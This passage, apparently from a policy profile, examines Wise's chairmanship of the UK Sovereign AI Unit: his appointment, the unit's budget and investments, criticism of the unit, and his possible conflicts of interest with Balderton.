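Wise worries that Britain will adopt AI too slowly. He told the Anglofuturism hosts that he was "freaking out" about AI more than most people in government, and that the state probably needed to speed up. By their account, he also thinks the people who build AI models are very bad at describing a good future because they are too "obsessed with the dystopian".

No detailed statement by Wise on AI safety or on regulating AI models has been found. The closest is a passage quoted by Fleetwood (2026), a supporter of the Sovereign AI Unit, in which Wise listed, as one view in a global debate, that sovereign AI means countries working together to "pause" development. In May 2026 he also discussed what Sifted called AI's "public perception problem".

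Others in British politics have said much more about AI policy than Wise. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wants the UK to lead in dealing with the technology's threats (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). The lawmaker behind an AI safety bill dismissed the idea of having to choose between innovation and regulation (Hogg, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). In 2019, Wise wanted guide-rails for technology companies, but he has not said publicly which ones AI companies need now.

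Wise expects AI to create more jobs than it displaces, as earlier technologies did. When one of the podcast's hosts asked what would happen if machines took over all mental and manual work, Wise called that an extremist argument. He said that a tractor once did the work of fifty men and calculators are already better than people at arithmetic, yet countries that handled such changes well became far richer.

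The usual reply is that a tractor could only do farm work, so people who left the land found jobs in factories and offices. An AI system that can do most kinds of thinking could also learn the new jobs, including many that Wise expects freelancers and founders to take up. If software can replace an accountant at a large firm, it can probably replace a self-employed one.

The idea is not confined to extremists. Fortune reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had endorsed *Start-Up Century*, predicted that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months. His timeline may well prove too short, and no rich country has yet seen mass unemployment among office workers. But low unemployment today is weak evidence for Wise's view, because companies take time to reorganise around a new technology even when it can already do the work.

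Wise expects Britain to feel the benefits of AI first in health care. He told the podcast that most of medicine has been "getting better at guessing", and that AI can now help doctors match a drug to a particular patient's cancer. He objected to political parties that want to keep AI out of the NHS, which he regards as a national advantage because of its size and single purpose. He has invested in this field since at least 2017, so he knows it well and stands to gain. Sophia Genetics is a reason for caution, because it still loses money despite having many hospital customers.

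The NHS could also help British AI companies by becoming a large early customer. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, argued that these companies lack such customers, while public services buy AI from established technology firms and so deepen the country's dependence on them. If that is right, Wise's hopes for British health companies depend as much on NHS purchasing as on investment.

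## Chairing the Sovereign AI Unit

The Sovereign AI Unit was government policy before Wise had any public role in it. The idea came from the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, a review that the technology investor Matt Clifford led for ministers. That June the government set aside £2 billion to carry out the plan, including up to £500 million to create the unit, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

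The unit began in DSIT, the technology department, and its remit covered computing, data, advanced models and the companies that use them, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). Its work also included agreements with the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The government therefore never meant AI sovereignty to exclude foreign suppliers.

Ministers announced Wise as chair on 20 November 2025. In the UK government's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, he said he wanted the fund to be the first choice of founders building essential parts of Britain's AI economy, and to "make a meaningful return for the British taxpayer".

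### Appointment, hours and term

The announcement did not explain how the government had chosen Wise, and neither did *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal and Boost Jobs, Growth* (2025), the letter that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sent to a House of Lords committee the next day. His was a direct ministerial appointment, in which a minister picks someone for a post that no law has created. DSIT (2024) described such appointments as usually short, advisory roles, such as leading a review or championing a subject. Ministers can make them without an open competition, and there is no sign that they held one for this post.

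A written answer to Parliament by the minister Ian Murray, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), lists Wise as "Sovereign AI Champion" for 10 days a year, from 21 November 2025 to 21 November 2026. The question also covered pay, but Murray gave no figure for anyone on the list, so it is unclear whether Wise is paid.

Wise's official commitment as chair is ten days a year, the same as Ian Hogarth's when he chaired the AI Safety Institute. Clifford worked one day a week as the prime minister's AI adviser. At the unit's launch in April 2026, Wise said that it had met one company's founders on a Monday, checked the business on Tuesday, decided on Wednesday and taken the founders out to celebrate on Thursday, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”*. If he was there throughout, the deal took four of his ten days. He may well work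 more than the official hours, but other people must be doing most of the investing.

His listed term has ended. Sovereign AI's website still named him as chair eight days later, on 29 November 2026, though the government does not appear to have announced an extension. The government probably extended his term quietly, since it would normally announce a new chair, but the website could also be out of date.

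### Who makes the decisions

In another written answer, *Sovereign AI Fund*, Narayan (2026) explained who controls the money. Ministers set the unit's mission, budget and appetite for risk, and answer to Parliament for them. The unit invests through British Technology Investments, a company the government already owned. The company's board lets an investment committee approve individual deals up to a set limit. The committee reports to that board every month, and also reports to a strategy board that oversees the whole programme.

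The managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, chairs the investment committee. She was a general partner at the venture firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, according to Sovereign AI (2026), and now holds a civil service post.

Narayan did not mention the chair's powers. Wise may chair the strategy board, which would give him a say in the unit's direction but not necessarily in each deal. He was probably more closely involved at first, because the unit announced its first two investments before Ashman's appointment became public in May 2026. At the launch he called himself and his colleagues "venture investors", and the unit's website still lists him on the investment team.

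### What the unit offers

An ordinary venture firm can offer money, advice and introductions. The unit adds several things that only a government controls.

The unit buys shares alongside private investors on similar terms. How much it invests in each company is less clear. The main text of Sovereign AI's home page gives a range of £1 million to £10 million, but the page's description for search engines gives £1 million to £20 million. Boardwave (2026), a network for software executives, also reported a £20 million cap. Perhaps £10 million is the usual limit for a first investment and £20 million is the most any company can receive.

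Companies that receive investment get visa decisions within one working day, and the unit pays for the first ten visas for research staff, according to Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026). The speed may matter more than the fee to a start-up trying to hire a researcher who also has an offer from California.

The unit also gives start-ups up to 1 million free GPU hours each on the AI Research Resource. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and a GPU hour is one chip running for an hour. The maximum award would keep about 114 chips running for a year, or about 1,370 for a month. At an illustrative rental price of £2 an hour, it would be worth £2 million. This is a lot for a company with a dozen staff, but far too little to train a model that competes with the largest American ones. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign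 AI fund* confirms that the hours are on the university's own machine, Isambard-AI.

In return for the computing time, some companies have given the unit a right of first refusal on future investment, which generally lets the holder invest before the company offers the opportunity to anyone else. The unit can therefore invest later in a start-up that does well with public computing, but it must still pay for the shares.

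### How much of the £500 million buys shares

The government has not published a breakdown of the £500 million. When the unit opened in April 2026, the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* described a £282 million offer for research and development, starting with a call for new datasets and other assets that AI companies could use. It also presented the £500 million as paying for a package that included investment and research funding, which suggests that the £282 million is part of the total.

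If so, at most £218 million is left for shares. That would pay for 21 investments of £10 million, or fewer if the unit keeps money back to invest again in its best companies, as venture firms usually do. More than half of the unit's budget would then go on grants and contracts that bring the taxpayer no shares, although Wise calls the unit a fund.

The government will spend some of this money as a customer. On 31 August 2026 it opened the first four competitions in a £100 million procurement scheme, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Companies will build and test systems for NHS productivity, military data, more efficient computing and the security of AI agents. They can receive some payment in advance and will keep the rights to what they invent. This partly addresses the Bennett School's complaint that British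 AI companies lack early public-sector customers. However, the four competitions are a trial, and hospitals will not have to buy a system even if it is demonstrated successfully.

The October 2026 Budget included another £60 million for investing directly in companies, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Koopman (2026) reported the same sum on Budget day in *Budget 2026*. Some sources give £140 million, perhaps because they include extra money for procurement. The £60 million alone would increase a £218 million pot for buying shares by more than a quarter.

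### The investments so far

The unit's first investment was in Callosum, a London company whose software lets different kinds of chip work together on one AI task. At the same time, the unit gave computing time to six start-ups, including Prima Mente, which studies brain diseases such as Alzheimer's, and Cosine, which makes coding agents that defence companies can run on their own machines. By the end of July the unit had bought shares in five companies and supported eleven in all, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. The unit added Fractile in November.

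| Company | Announced in 2026 | What it is developing | What is known of the funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | April | Software to combine different chips | Unit's share undisclosed |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April | AI that learns from its own experience | $1.1 billion in total |
| Isomorphic Labs | May | AI for designing medicines | Unit joined a larger round |
| CuspAI | July | AI for finding new materials | Jeff Bezos also invested |
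| Olix | July | Chips for running AI models | At least £100 million or $100 million in total |
| Fractile | November | Chips for running AI models | Over £500 million in total |

The unit's published strategy is to invest early, when its money can most affect a company's future. Callosum fits this well. Ineffable Intelligence was also new, but its founder, David Silver, had led Google DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. According to *British Business Bank backs UK AI firm with USD $20m* (Bacudo, 2026), the company raised $1.1 billion from investors including Sequoia, Nvidia and Google. Even a £20 million investment from the unit would have been under 3% of that.

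Fractile is harder to describe as an early investment. Its round was larger than the unit's whole original budget and valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). At that valuation, £10 million buys 0.2% of the company, far less than the 15–20% that Balderton seeks at Series A. If Fractile's shares rise tenfold, the taxpayer's £10 million will still become £100 million, but a 0.2% stake gives the unit almost no say in whether the company stays British.

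The unit's chip investments are also the ones that best fit Wise's views on sovereignty. Olix and Fractile design chips for inference, which means running trained models. If either succeeds, Britain will have another supplier and a product that other countries want to buy. The government has separately promised to buy up to £100 million of British AI chips that meet a set performance standard. It could therefore become both a shareholder in and a customer of the same company, which would help the company but make it harder to tell whether its chips had sold on merit.

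### Criticism and Wise's replies

On the Anglofuturism podcast, Wise addressed two opposite complaints: that the state should stay out of venture investing, and that £500 million is far too little to matter. He thought both were partly fair.

Critics of the state choosing companies usually argue that officials lose none of their own money when they choose badly, and that politicians may push them towards popular or struggling firms. Wise answers that the unit invests on commercial terms. He told the launch audience that a company must have the potential to be "a huge commercial success", and he has argued that taxpayers, who bear the losses, should also keep the gains. This is a better deal for taxpayers than a grant, which brings them nothing if the company becomes valuable.

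Investing alongside private firms also protects the state from overpaying, because the other investors are risking their own funds on the same company. But the more eager private investors are, the less the company needs public money. Ineffable Intelligence would almost certainly have gone ahead without the British government. The best defence of that investment is financial, since the most sought-after companies can turn investors away and the unit was allowed to invest.

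Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* converts the unit's £500 million to about $669 million, which is about 1% of Anthropic's $65 billion round. At the launch, Wise said the unit's cheques, generally £5 million to £10 million, could still change the course of a young company. When the company later needs more money, he said, the unit can introduce it to leading investors and to the British Business Bank, the government's development bank.

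This reply is convincing for a company like Callosum. £10 million is still useful to a start-up that needs it, even if Anthropic needs thousands of times as much. The reply is weaker for Fractile and Ineffable, which had already found leading investors. It also doesn't address the problem Wise considers most serious, which is that Britain lacks institutions able to finance a company once it needs billions. The British Business Bank put only $20 million into Ineffable, so it can't fill that gap either.

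Wise told the story of the four-day deal to rebut venture investors who expected the unit to be slow and bureaucratic. The deal shows that the unit can move quickly, but it is unclear whether it should, because one day is very little time to examine a company before spending public money on it. Wise and his colleagues consulted people in the field around the world before Balderton backed Prior Labs. Private firms also sometimes decide in days, but they do not have to explain a failure to Parliament.

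Another objection is that some of the companies are not very British. Isomorphic Labs is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Odyssey, which received computing time, has operations in California as well as a British research team. The government says that every company it supports has a "meaningful presence" in the UK. It considers a company anchored there if its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of its staff are in the country.

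A company has to meet only one of those criteria, and none of them concerns ownership. DeepMind would have passed the test both before and after Google bought it. The test fits Wise's view of the DeepMind sale, and it makes sense if the aim is jobs and tax revenue. It does less to address the risk of a foreign government cutting Britain off, because an American parent company must obey American law wherever its researchers live.

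Representatives of the creative industries fear that the unit will support companies that train models on copyrighted work without permission. They want it to require companies to respect copyright and be open about their training data. Wise does not appear to have replied in public. The issue hardly affects chip designers, or CuspAI, which can train its models of materials without novels or songs. It could matter for Odyssey, whose models are trained on images, sounds and words. Writing these requirements into the unit's investment and computing agreements would be a simple remedy, at least for new companies.

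### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister in July 2026. Responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, while a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took on much of the work with companies. Raconteur reported that the two departments now share governance of the Sovereign AI Unit.

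The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, called the break-up of DSIT a mistake, arguing that spreading its work across three departments with wider briefs would make coordination harder. The unit now sits alongside a new AI Taskforce, which drives the government's overall strategy. Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce and Narayan leads it, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

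The upheaval does not seem to have slowed the unit so far. The government announced the Olix investment about a week after the changes and opened the procurement competitions a month later. Narayan provides some continuity because he kept the AI brief, gained a seat at cabinet meetings and now works across both departments. But Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary when Wise became chair, has left that job, and the department that appointed him no longer exists. It is therefore more important to know who now decides whether Wise stays as chair, and on what terms.

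### Conflicts of interest

Wise remained a partner at Balderton when he took the post, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding*. The government presumably wanted him because, as an active investor, he knows the market and the people in it. Because he still invests, the unit's decisions could also affect his income.

The clearest conflict would arise if the unit supported a company that Balderton partly owned. Suppose a Balderton fund held 10% of a start-up, and a government contract raised the start-up's value by £100 million. The fund's stake would gain £10 million. If the fund was already in profit and carried interest was 20%, £2 million of that would go to the firm and its partners. Less obvious conflicts could arise if the unit turned down a competitor of a Balderton company, or if Wise learned a start-up's confidential plans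 through the unit and Balderton later considered investing in it.

There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, or that any company has received money from both Balderton and the unit. Balderton is not among the investors named in the announcements about Ineffable and Fractile, although both lists are partial. The unit launched at the headquarters of Wayve, a Balderton portfolio company, but Wayve received none of the support announced that day.

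DSIT's rules required its appointees to declare any private interest, their own or a close relative's, that might conflict or appear to conflict with their public duties. The department kept a public register of declarations by people ministers had appointed directly, and added Hogarth's in October 2024. Wise should therefore have made a declaration too, but no declaration or recusal terms appear to be public. He may have agreed recusal terms privately.

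In May 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether personal or political connections had influenced the choice of the fund's leader. Narayan replied that Ashman had won a five-stage competition with over 60 candidates, in which ministers took no part. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) says that she stays out of decisions that involve her personal or financial interests, under arrangements agreed with DSIT's most senior official. These statements do not cover Wise, who joined by a different route and still works for a firm that invests in the same market.

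The importance of his recusal depends on his powers as chair, which the government has not described. If he only advises on strategy, he has few deals to stay out of, though even choosing priority fields could favour companies that Balderton owns. If he helps to choose companies, the public needs to know which ones he must leave to others. The government could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing his declaration of interests and a short account of what the chair decides.
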